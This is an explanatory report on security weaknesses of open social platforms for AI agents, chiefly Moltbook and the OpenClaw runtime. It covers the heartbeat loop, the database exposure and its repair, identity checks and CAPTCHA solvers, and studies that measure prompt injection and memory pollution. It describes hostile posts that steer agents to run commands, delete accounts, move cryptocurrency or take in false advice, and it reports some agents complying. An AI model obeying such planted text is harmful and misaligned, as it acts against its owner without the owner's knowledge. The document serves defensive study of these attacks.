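# Security vulnerabilities of open social platforms for AI agents, and why they are hard to patch

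## How social platforms for AI agents work

An agent social platform is a website where AI agents post, comment, vote and message one another, and anyone can register an agent. The best known is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Like Reddit, it groups posts into topic communities, called submolts, where agents vote posts up or down and comment in branching threads. Officially, people may only watch.

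Social platforms for AI agents are hard to secure because their readers are agents with access to their owners' files and accounts. An agent on Moltbook may act on a malicious post before its owner knows the post exists, whereas a person reading such a post on Reddit still has to be persuaded to act on it.

### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A program called the runtime sends text to the model and checks the output for a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, run a command or send an email. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no more requests.

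Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source runtime that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Articles from January 2026 call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI, and the non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now looks after the project. OpenClaw runs on the computer of the agent's owner, the person or organisation whose accounts and data the agent can use. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the owner talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app.

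The model works from its context window, the text it takes in at one time. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how OpenClaw and its many imitators fill this window. At the start of a session, the runtime inserts the workspace files, which are separate text files on the owner's machine for rules of behaviour, a persona, facts about the owner and long-term memory. The owner's messages, the model's replies and tool results follow. When the context grows too long, the runtime replaces the older part with a summary. Before doing so, it may have a model decide what is worth keeping and write that to the memory files for later sessions.

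Text from a conversation can enter an agent's durable memory without any action by the owner. The agent can also edit its workspace files directly with its usual file tools, and a plain text file doesn't record who wrote each line.

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that the workspace folder is only where an agent's file tools start. The tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the owner switches on a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions from changing the host computer). OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still had the sandbox off by default.

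Owners extend their agents with skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. OpenClaw advises owners to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This advice is sound, since *ClawdPwned* describes malicious skills.

### One cycle of the heartbeat

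Moltbook itself is distributed as a skill. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, published two days after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's site. The agent reads the file, registers an account and returns a claim link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership. The file also contains an instruction for the agent to add an entry to its heartbeat list.

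The heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent to check outside sources and act without a request from its owner. When at least four hours have passed since the agent's last visit to Moltbook, the site's heartbeat entry has the agent download further instructions from the site and follow them. Once this entry is in place, the owner doesn't need to do anything.

1. The timer fires. By default this happens every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The runtime sends the model a fixed prompt in the form of an ordinary user message.
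2. The runtime assembles the context window from the workspace files, the conversation so far and the heartbeat list.
3. The model finds a Moltbook visit due and requests it. The runtime fetches the site's current instructions and the latest posts.
4. The posts come back as the result of a tool call and join the same text as the owner's instructions. The model reads all of it together.
5. The model picks its next step, which may be a comment, a vote, a private message, a note to memory, or a call to any other tool the agent has. The runtime carries it out with the owner's permissions. An email provider or a code repository that receives the request sees the owner's credentials and has no reason to object.
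6. If nothing seems to need the owner's attention, the runtime suppresses the model's closing reply. The owner sees nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, which ran the heartbeat in the same session as the owner's chat. A post that the agent fetched overnight could therefore still be in the context window when the owner asked a question the next morning. A change proposed in February would prune uneventful heartbeat turns from the record, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the wider problem would remain because background reading and the owner's conversation would still share a memory.

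OpenClaw has since moved the heartbeat list out of its workspace file and into a separate store. The default prompt now tells the model not to revive tasks from old chats, and owners are supposed to set up recurring checks as separate scheduled jobs. These changes make a default installation quieter, but the heartbeat still runs in the main session by default. OpenClaw offers a fresh session for each run as an option, and recommends it mainly because it costs less. The runtime may keep the outcome of even a silent run as background for the owner's next message.

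In this cycle, the agent receives Moltbook's instructions and posts, which call for different kinds of trust. The agent is meant to follow the instructions, so whoever controls the site can influence every agent that checks in. Willison said he hoped the site's owner would never abuse this power or suffer a break-in. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the AI security company Irregular, raises the same concern and compares the maintainer's position to that of a cryptocurrency promoter who can turn on the buyers. The posts come from strangers, and the agent is only supposed to read and answer them.

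### How many agents, and whose

On 6 June 2026, Moltbook's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 of them human-verified. Neither figure measures how many agents take part. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments up to 6 October and found 184,909 agents that had ever written anything, about one for every sixteen registered in June. Weekly activity peaked near 124,000 agents during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, which would leave roughly 12,000 or fewer. The agents still active write about 10,000 new posts a day.

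Even these numbers omit agents that fetch posts but never reply, which are as exposed to a malicious post as agents that reply often.

De Marzo and colleagues report that in early February the cloud security company Wiz traced the 1.5 million agents then registered to about 17,000 owners. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected the output of 181,585 agents up to mid-June. Only 30,076 met the test for a regular schedule, which required an account at least 15 days old, at least ten evenly spaced posts or comments, and no more than one gap longer than a week. The researchers also interviewed 11 owners, who had all configured their agents themselves.

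The timing of an agent's posts helps show whether a person prompted them. An agent on a heartbeat posts at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it breaks the pattern. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to study the posts that had made Moltbook famous, in which agents seemed to found religions or declare hostility to humanity, and concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven them.

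That finding makes the security problem more serious, because it means an attacker does not need an agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz, who gained access to Moltbook's exposed database that winter, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. Later in February, Moltbook added a puzzle in garbled text that a model solves faster than a human can, but a person with a script can hand the puzzle to a model.

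Other social platforms for agents soon followed Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues note that by February 2026, one directory listed more than 50 active destinations for agents, including counterparts of X, Stack Overflow, LinkedIn and Tinder, as well as job markets and virtual worlds. New ones keep appearing, some with even fewer access controls. In August, Rheingold (2026), a writer on online communities, pointed to a forum called 1F916 that has no login or accounts. It identifies agents only by a cryptographic key, and people may also post by hand. Most of the published security work concerns Moltbook and OpenClaw, but the cycle of fetching, reading and acting would be much the same on any of these sites.

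### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a post about growing tomatoes might end with a request that every agent reading it finish its next comment with the word "marmalade". If an agent does so, a stranger has steered it without any request from its owner. This example is harmless, but a stranger could use the same method to ask an agent for a file.

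Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor writes something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the fragments of text that a model processes. The model can only infer which parts come from its owner. It may well infer correctly, but the result may differ on the next run, so an agent that ignores a hostile post today can obey it tomorrow.

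People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker has forbidden. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model company. Prompt injection harms the agent's owner, because the agent follows someone else's instructions without the owner's knowledge.

How much damage follows depends on what the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for one kind of damage, the theft of data. An agent is open to it when it combines

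- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, and
- the ability to communicate with the outside.

This kind of theft requires all three conditions, which are private data to steal, untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and outside communication to send the data out. Joining Moltbook gives an agent the last two, because the feed is untrusted content and a public comment is outside communication. Access to the owner's email or files adds the first. Willison observed in January that people were buying separate computers just to run OpenClaw, but still connecting them to their private email.

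An agent can also do harm without sending data to anyone, for example by deleting a folder because a stranger told it to. Irregular therefore widens the test to authority (access to privileged systems, or the power to act in the owner's name), exposure (outside text that can steer the agent now or persist into later runs) and action (any effect on the outside world, including irreversible ones). The wider test covers unauthorised spending, wrecked files, messages sent under the owner's name and attacks on the agent's own standing instructions. In the design that Irregular examined, the heartbeat list was a file that the agent could edit, so a hostile post copied into it once would come back as a task at every heartbeat.

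The wider test describes the danger more accurately, but it gives the owner fewer ways to reduce it. Under Willison's version, the owner can withhold private data, since many agents can do useful work without it. Under the wider test, the owner can only reduce the agent's exposure, because an agent with no authority and no ability to act is hardly worth running. But exposure is part of the reason for joining a social platform. Some of the harm is also not visible to any single owner. Irregular likens the whole population of agents to an "opt-in botnet". A botnet is a mass of hijacked computers under one person's control, but here the owners have connected the machines themselves.

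### Who can change what

A patch is a change to software or its configuration that removes a vulnerability from systems already in use. Patching requires that someone knows what the fault is, that someone can correct it, and that the correction can reach the affected machines. All three conditions were met when Wiz reported Moltbook's open database. The operator ran the servers and fixed the problem within hours.

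Prompt injection meets the first assumption but fits the others poorly. Willison listed more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had used injection to extract data. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the model remained as susceptible to injection as before. A vendor can make such a fix when it controls the whole product, but no single vendor controls an agent on Moltbook. The agent's owner has combined one party's model with another's runtime, added skills from a registry and connected the agent to a site that someone else operates. Willison says plainly that no vendor can protect people who combine tools in this way.

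Different parties would have to implement the remedies that Irregular proposes. Short-lived sandboxes and narrowly limited credentials require work from both the runtime's developers and the agent's owner. Cryptographic signatures on skills require a registry to check them. A manifest that declares what each skill may access has no effect until a runtime enforces it.

| Party | What it can change | How the change reaches agents already running |
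|---|---|---|
| Platform operator (Meta, for Moltbook) | Servers, accounts, which posts the feed shows, and the instructions that visiting agents download | At the agent's next visit |
| Agent software maintainers (the OpenClaw Foundation) | How sessions and memory work, default permissions, the sandbox, approval steps for risky actions | When the owner installs a new version, and then only where the owner's own settings do not override it |
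| Skill registry (ClawHub) | Which skills it lists and how it checks them | Through new downloads; an installed copy stays until the owner updates or removes it |
| Model provider (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others) | How readily the model obeys instructions in outside text, and any filters on the provider's servers | At once for filters on its servers; for a new model, usually when the owner selects it |
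| Owner | Which accounts, files and tools the agent has, which sites it visits, which skills it keeps, what its memory contains | At once, but only on the owner's own agents |

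## Securing the platform's servers and accounts

Moltbook's best-known security failure came from missing access rules in the site's database and had little to do with language models. By adding the rules, the operator fixed the vulnerability for every agent at once, without asking their owners to do anything.

### A public key without access rules

Moltbook runs on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. On many sites, a visitor's browser can reach the database only through a server program, which controls what is fetched. Supabase also lets the browser query the database directly. Each query carries a publishable key that anyone can read in the site's code.

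Exposing the publishable key is safe if the database has row-level security, meaning rules for who may read or change each row of a table. For example, a rule might let an agent read only its own messages. The key then does little more than identify its project, but if the rules are missing, anyone with the key can use the database like an administrator.

On Moltbook they were missing. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the publishable key within minutes. They then asked the database for a few agents' names and API keys. (An agent's API key is a secret string that it sends with every request, much like a password.) The query should have produced an empty list or an error. Instead it returned the keys of some of the site's most popular agents. Error messages also hinted at the names of other tables, and in the end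 the researchers found about 4.75 million exposed records, including

- API keys for about 1.5 million agents, along with the claim tokens and verification codes that owners use to take charge of a new agent,
- about 35,000 email addresses, and
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook stored unencrypted.

The email addresses included 29,631 from the early-access list for a planned developer product. Many people on that list may never have run an agent on Moltbook.

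Some of the private conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which agents had sent one another in plain text, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at an unrelated company. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes this mix of owners' personal data and agents' working credentials as new to social platforms. Its search of text on Moltbook also found strings that looked like keys to cloud and payment services, and row-level security can't protect a secret once an agent has posted it publicly.

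Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of Moltbook's code. Wiz has seen the same kind of error in other sites built this way, and suggests that AI coding tools should switch on row-level security by default. That default seems right for careful and careless builders alike, because a missing access rule causes no visible fault.

### The repair

Wiz first wrote to Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026 and sent the details 18 minutes later.

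| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read agents' keys and owners' email addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
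| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the early-access list |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures them |

Moltbook took just under three hours to repair its database. Wiz traces the whole problem to a single configuration setting, but row-level security applies to each table separately, and a rule for reading data doesn't cover writing it. Moltbook fixed the gaps Wiz had reported, and Wiz then checked for others. An operator can avoid these repeated fixes by listing every table, denying all access to each, and then allowing only what the site needs.

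Checking the result is also simple. A tester who isn't logged in tries to read and write every table, and every attempt the site doesn't intend to allow should fail. Wiz unintentionally saw one such attempt fail on Moltbook. It had replaced the text of a post with a disclosure notice to prove that it could edit posts, and after the fix it could no longer change the text back. Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later.

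The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the same hole independently, and 404 Media first reported it on 31 January. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media verified the exposure itself. O'Reilly had also found OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, which Okta's *Agents run amok* attributes to owners who had misconfigured the proxy servers in front of them. Moltbook's operator could not fix those panels, so each owner had to fix their own.

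Securing the database did not cancel the keys that someone might already have copied. To cancel them, Moltbook had to issue new ones. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly said that replacing the keys would lock out every agent, and that the site could send out new ones only if it had recorded a way to contact each owner. By then Schlicht had stopped answering O'Reilly, who assumed that the old keys still worked.

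Moltbook went offline and reset all API keys, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Li reports that the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and ended on 3 February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the starting date, but only 1 February fits the 44 hours, and Wiz was still editing a live Moltbook post in the early hours of that day. If the site closed that afternoon, a stolen key remained usable for about 16 hours after the last database fix.

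After the reset, most of the first accounts to return appeared to be prompted by humans. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had the irregular timing that Li associates with human prompting, compared with 36.9% overall. An agent that only followed its heartbeat stayed locked out until its owner noticed.

Neither account of the reset mentions the claim tokens. By O'Reilly's count, owners had verified only a little over 16,000 agents, so anyone holding the leaked tokens could have claimed the other 1.47 million or so before their owners did. After a leak like this, an operator should replace every secret in the exposed tables, including those that agents don't use day to day.

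### Why write access is worse here

Wiz considers the ability to edit posts a far greater risk than the data leak, because agents may act on the altered text. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that millions of agents could pick up a planted instruction. That figure is probably too high, because few of the registered agents are active.

Still, an intruder with write access could rewrite a post that thousands of agents are already reading. The new text would appear under the original author's name and, unlike a stranger's new post, would not have to compete for attention.

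O'Reilly described a subtler version, in which someone with an agent's key posts instructions from its account. Agents read their own past posts on the site and tend to trust them, so the agent might later follow the instructions as if they were its own earlier thoughts. This is a plausible risk, but neither O'Reilly nor Wiz reports a case of it happening.

Wiz does not report any way to change the instruction files that agents download from Moltbook, which would have been an even more serious vulnerability.

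### Who is behind an account

Attackers can no longer take over other people's accounts this way now that the database is closed, but they can still open new ones. ClawHub's copy of Moltbook's instructions for agents includes the line "Your API key is your identity". To get a key, an agent only has to send a name and a short description. A person can use the key as easily as a model can, because a post is an ordinary web request. Gizmodo mentions a public project, available in the first week, that let people post without an agent.

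Registration was just as open. Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. Wiz counted roughly 17,000 owners, who had verified only about 16,000 agents, roughly one each. Most of the platform's 1.5 million agents therefore probably had no identifiable owner, so the average of 88 agents per owner is a poor guide to how many a typical owner ran.

Accounts are easy to create, which makes it easy to flood the feed. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) traced 7,179 posts on 31 January to two accounts that probably had a single operator. The larger campaign produced 4,999 posts in one minute. The smaller one contained a prompt injection, text disguised as system messages that told agents to upvote and follow. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in an early sample, nearly all of them on 5 February, two days after Moltbook reopened with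 new keys. Their share then fell to 0.5%, which Li credits to action by the platform, but new high-volume accounts partly replaced them. Later researchers, quoted in The Decoder, also saw signs of "multi-account orchestration".

*Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls the result "attribution fog". Investigators can't easily tell whether a hostile post came from an agent's owner, from someone with a stolen key, or from an agent that had taken in hostile text. As 10a Labs argues, the attack works the same way on an agent that reads the post whether a person or a model sent it. Knowing who is behind an account is useful mainly for limiting how much one person can post and for removing that person afterwards.

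### The reverse CAPTCHA

In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that is meant to be easier for programs than for people, the reverse of an ordinary CAPTCHA. According to a copy of Moltbook's instructions on skills.cat, a new post may stay hidden until the agent solves a maths challenge, though trusted agents and administrators are exempt. The challenge is a short word problem, typically about lobsters, written with scrambled capitals and stray punctuation.

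The puzzle tests only whether someone can produce the answer, not who decided to post or who wrote the text, so a person with a script can get through. Ready-made tools for this are public, including *Moltbook Verification Solver*, which ClawHub lists with a warning that it can bypass an anti-abuse check.

The developer of another solver, *moltbook-verify* on PyPI, argues that people can read the garbled text and answer in seconds, and that the puzzle mostly blocks small models running on owners' own machines. If so, it keeps out some genuine agents while letting in people with a script. It may still make spam a little harder, since 5,000 posts would need 5,000 correct answers.

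Other companies have tried the same idea. GitHub's *BOTCHA* is a free package that offers agent-only sites a similar test. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes a garbled maths puzzle for agents signing up to Browser Use, which makes tools for agents that work in web browsers. The company had retired the puzzle by August 2026, and now tells most users to create an API key and give it to their agent.

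### What other identity checks can prove

An operator has better options than the puzzle, but they solve different problems.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner verification | Someone in control of an outside account, such as one on X, has claimed the agent | Whether that person controls other accounts, and who writes the posts |
| Reverse CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Whether a person or a model wrote the post |
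| Rate limits | Nothing about identity; they cap what one account can do | How many accounts one person has |
| Signed agent identity | The holder of a particular secret key signed this exact text | Who holds the key, and whether the text is safe |

A rate limit only works if it is lower than the rate of the abuse. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which used data up to 29 March, reports a limit of about 100 requests a minute on Moltbook's API. That would have stopped an account from making 4,999 posts in one minute. It would not necessarily have stopped the busiest of Li's four commenters, whose roughly 46,000 comments would average only 32 a minute if spread over a full day. Posting and commenting need their own, much lower limits. These should apply to each verified owner as well as each agent, or an attacker can get around them by registering more agents.

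Owner verification makes such limits possible, but it is only as strong as the outside account it relies on. Someone who can buy or create 50 X accounts can become 50 owners. According to Gizmodo, O'Reilly tricked Grok, the chatbot on X, into creating and verifying an account on Moltbook.

Signed identity would help with the kind of breach that Wiz found. Each agent would keep a private key on its owner's machine, and Moltbook would store only the matching public key. The agent would use its private key to sign each post, and anyone with the public key could check the signature. If Moltbook had worked this way, a thief who copied the table of agents could not have used it to post as them, and any post that an intruder edited would no longer have matched its signature.

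This protection would work only if readers got the public keys from somewhere other than the database, because an intruder who can write to it might replace an agent's key as well as its posts. The runtime would also have to check each signature before passing the post to the model, which would require new software on owners' machines. A malicious skill might steal the private key, which would be stored on a computer that the agent can search.

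For a platform like Moltbook, owner verification combined with limits per owner is probably the better first step, because it requires no change to anyone's agent and immediately makes mass posting harder. But neither these measures nor signatures make a post safe to read, since a verified agent that has followed a stranger's hostile instructions can sign the next hostile post with its own valid key.

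### Changes under Meta

On 16 March, six days after announcing the purchase, Moltbook introduced new terms of service and cancelled all existing API keys, according to the small news site Claw Times. To reconnect an agent, its owner had to accept the terms and complete human verification. The reset, the second general one in six weeks, disabled any keys stolen since February, along with any agents whose owners had lost interest.

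The old terms made the AI responsible for what an agent posted. The new terms make owners fully responsible for their agents' actions and set a minimum age of 13, DigitalToday reports. Owners still needed an X account to sign up. The new terms give Meta clearer grounds for removing an owner, but they won't deter an attacker who uses a throwaway account.

The share of verified agents had already risen before Meta's changes, from about 1% when O'Reilly looked at the start of February to about 7% around the time of the purchase, when Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* reported just under 200,000 out of 2.8 million. It was still about 7% in June. This verification concerns the agents' owners, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, whose data run to almost two weeks after the new terms, found that Moltbook still "does not enforce or verify agent authenticity".

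Meta promised "innovative, secure agentic experiences" in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The company does not appear to have announced any further changes to Moltbook's security since March.

### What the server repair could not undo

The database had been open for up to four days before Wiz's report. Wiz says it deleted everything it had accessed, but at least one other researcher had found the same flaw, and others may have found it without telling anyone. If any of them copied email addresses or conversations, nobody can take those copies back. Moltbook could cancel its own keys, but the OpenAI keys in private messages remained valid until their owners cancelled them with OpenAI. An owner who never saw the messages between agents might not know that a key needed cancelling.

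The posts are harder to repair. Wiz notes that because the database was open, every post, vote and karma score (an account's reputation on the site) from that period is in doubt. With a backup or a log of changes, Moltbook could find altered posts and restore them. But an intruder could have edited a post, waited for agents to read it, and changed it back. Any agent that read the edited version might have acted on it or saved it to its memory files, which are on the owner's computer, where Moltbook can't change them.

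## Testing what posts can make agents do and remember

A hostile post can make an agent act as soon as it reads the post, for example by opening a link or running a command. The agent may also do nothing visible at first, but keep what it read and use it days later when its owner asks a question. Testers can measure the immediate effect by publishing a post with a harmless request and counting the agents that comply. To measure the delayed effect, they also have to inspect the agents' memory, so they need to run the agents themselves.

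### A harmless link on the live site

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* is the clearest test on Moltbook itself of whether posts can make agents act immediately. Zenity, an AI security company, published posts linking to a website it controlled and logged each visitor's internet address. In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 different addresses in over 70 countries. Zenity used only functions that any Moltbook account has. It deliberately did not use the website to give agents harmful instructions.

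Zenity's first post, written by hand, drew five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. A reworded version drew no votes or comments. The wording might have been worse, or fewer agents might have been checking the site at the time. To find out which, Zenity saved a copy of Moltbook's newest posts on its own server, swapped one of them for a test post, and had its own agents read the copy. These agents ran on GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

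The test agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. Posts that told a story or asked an open question about how agents work did much better. Zenity doesn't give success rates for these trials, so the size of the difference is unclear. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on a filter for obvious injections, because such a filter mainly removes posts that capable models already ignore.

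On the live site, Moltbook's ranking hindered Zenity more than the agents' caution did. The "Hot" list is supposed to rotate, but some posts had been near the top for more than 17 days. Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten. In the list of newest posts, spam quickly pushed everything else out of view. Zenity says in one passage that a post stayed visible for under a minute, and in another that it stayed visible for five to ten minutes.

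Moltbook's instructions at the time suggested that agents check in every 30 minutes. If their timers are spread evenly, a post that stays visible for five minutes reaches about one in six agents, and one visible for one minute reaches about one in thirty.

Moltbook also limited each account to one post every 30 minutes, or one every two hours during the account's first day, and suspended accounts that repeated a post. Zenity got around these limits by running several accounts, which also upvoted one another's posts. Zenity shows one post with 35 upvotes, 14 of them from its own accounts.

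Because the "Hot" list was frozen, agents also fetched the same old posts at every visit and commented on them again, which Zenity believes is how some threads reached 113,000 comments. A hostile post in that list would have reached most visiting agents at every check for weeks.

The figure of 1,000 is an uncertain count of agents, because several agents can share an internet address and one agent can use several. Zenity concludes that "hundreds" of agents were active and calls its measurement a lower bound. It says its map shows only agents, but doesn't explain how it excluded people or other software that followed the same links.

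The test shows that a stranger's post can get agents to fetch a page that the stranger controls. Such a page can hold much longer instructions than a post, and its author can change it after a moderator has checked the link. A visit alone isn't a compromise, since many owners would be happy for their agent to open a link in an interesting post.

### Counting hostile posts

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Norwegian institute Simula found prompt injections in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from Moltbook's first 72 hours. Their sample covered a little under half of the posts then on the site.

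In their summary, the researchers also attribute 61% of "API injection attempts" and 86% of manipulation content to one actor. The 61% is 17 of 28 comments that contained commands for Moltbook's API, and the 86% is 18 of 21 matches for manipulative language, so neither is a share of the 506 posts. The researchers had collected only about 1% of the site's comments, so either figure could easily change with a larger sample.

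A different account wrote more of the 506 posts than any other, with 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates. It was one of the two spam accounts that *When Agents Talk* traced. Banning it would have removed at most an eighth of the injections, so the activity was less concentrated than the summary suggests.

Other researchers counted different things. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of posts and comments for seven kinds of attack. Commands for the site's API made up 61.5% of the matches, social engineering (manipulating the reader through persuasion or deceit) 31.9%, and prompt injection in their narrower sense only 3.7%. *When Agents Talk* used a model to sort 17 days of posts, and an expert then reviewed the posts the model flagged as explicitly malicious. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) measured any language that might prompt an agent to act,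 which could include a harmless tutorial.

| Study | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with prompt injection | 506 of 19,802 posts | 2.6% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Matches for seven kinds of attack | 15,915 in 483,065 posts and comments | 3.3% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Explicitly malicious posts | 3,378 of 228,684 posts | 1.5% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 41,793 of 228,684 posts | 18.3% |
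| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | Posts with action-inducing language | 7,173 of 39,026 posts | 18.4% |

Most of the gap between 1.5% and 18% comes from differing definitions. The low figures are a better guide to how much an operator should remove. The high ones suggest how much ordinary conversation a filter would catch if it blocked everything resembling an instruction or a push to act.

An agent that checks Moltbook all day can encounter many malicious posts even if they make up only 1.5% of the total. Moltbook's instructions had agents fetch 15 new posts at a time, so if malicious posts were spread evenly, about one check in five would include at least one. But they came in bursts, so some checks would have returned many and most would have returned none. The attempts also continued after the launch. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a later and larger release from the project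 behind the count of 506, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection.

*Agents in the Wild* also reports that attack posts received six times the score of normal posts, and concludes that the site's ranking amplified them. The comparison is weak because four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Each scored between about 586,000 and 731,000, though the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Moltbook's table of votes was open to tampering at the time, and one post in the same dataset described a bug that let an account vote many times. The scores may reflect vote manipulation more than what agents found persuasive.

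### Attempts, visits and compromise

Counts of hostile posts measure what attackers tried. Several researchers also watched what happened when agents met these attempts.

*Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* describes Rufio, an agent that the identity security company Permiso sent to Moltbook to look for threats. Rufio posted warnings and soon received replies containing prompt injections, including one designed to make it delete its own account. Permiso also saw attempts to make agents alter their persona files, and two accounts promoting financial schemes with the same cryptocurrency wallet. Rufio detected new attempts every few hours. Permiso doesn't report that Rufio obeyed any of them, but Rufio's job was to hunt for attacks, so its behavior is a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would react.

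For *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company Tenable posed as an agent. The first three replies to a post on a popular board were spam: two requests to run a command and one for the supposed agent's cryptocurrency wallet. The researcher then tried to get other agents to run a command or reveal details of their computers, with "minimal success". Friendly interview questions worked better, and some agents gave their owners' first names and hobbies. The researcher saw nothing to suggest that agents were "being compromised in bulk".

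Agents' replies to hostile posts included both warnings and compliance. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, where it tried to get them to set up cryptocurrency transfers. Some agents posted warnings underneath. Zenity had not verified whether any transfer took place. In *Agents in the Wild*, 7.5% of replies to attack posts were defensive and 4.9% were compliant, while 17% discussed the post philosophically.

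A reply claiming compliance is weak evidence that an agent acted, since a model can say it has done something without doing it. An agent can also comply without replying. A better test asks for something the tester can observe directly. For example, one post in the *Agents in the Wild* data contained a hidden instruction to reply with a particular word and the agent's username. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports a case in which an account asked agents to post on a certain board and repeat its invitation. Some apparently independent agents did so, but the request didn't spread beyond them.

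There is good evidence that attackers published hostile text, that agents read it, and that some agents followed its instructions to take small actions. None of these studies documents an agent handing over a password or moving money because of a Moltbook post. This could still have happened, because the traces would be on the owner's computer or in the owner's accounts, which the researchers couldn't check.

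### From a post to later advice

Zhang and colleagues studied the delayed effect, which they call memory pollution, in which false or hostile outside content enters an agent's memory and shapes what it does later. They divide the process into exposure, memory and behaviour. The agent first comes across a false claim during a heartbeat. The claim stays in the context window, and the agent may also write it to a memory file. Later the claim changes an answer or a decision.

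The attacker in this study can post, run several accounts and perhaps moderate a board, but can't see or change anything on the owner's machine.

To test this without misleading real agents, Zhang and colleagues built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook that uses the site's published code. Each trial had its own empty board, so posts from one couldn't affect another. Five OpenClaw agents with different personas visited the replica, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

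The researchers wrote nine false recommendations in three domains:

- **Software.** A post recommended a version of a real program with a known security flaw.
- **Finance.** A post preferred one invented cryptocurrency service over another and left out a serious weakness in its design.
- **Academic references.** A post praised a research paper that didn't exist.

The agent then got a task on the same subject, such as choosing a version or listing key papers. Another copy of Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer followed the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

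In the first study, the task came right after the heartbeat, in the same session. The highest overall rate of following the false claim was 61%, which occurred when the post came from a moderator or the board's owner, every comment agreed with it, and the agent had the "Bold" persona, which favours risk and dismisses warnings. Under the same social conditions, the average across all five personas was about 47%. The "Skeptical" agent followed the false claim in 17% of trials.

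Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's rank. One doubtful comment sharply lowered the rate even for a moderator's post, while an ordinary account's post with unanimous support remained quite persuasive. This favours attackers, because creating supporting accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

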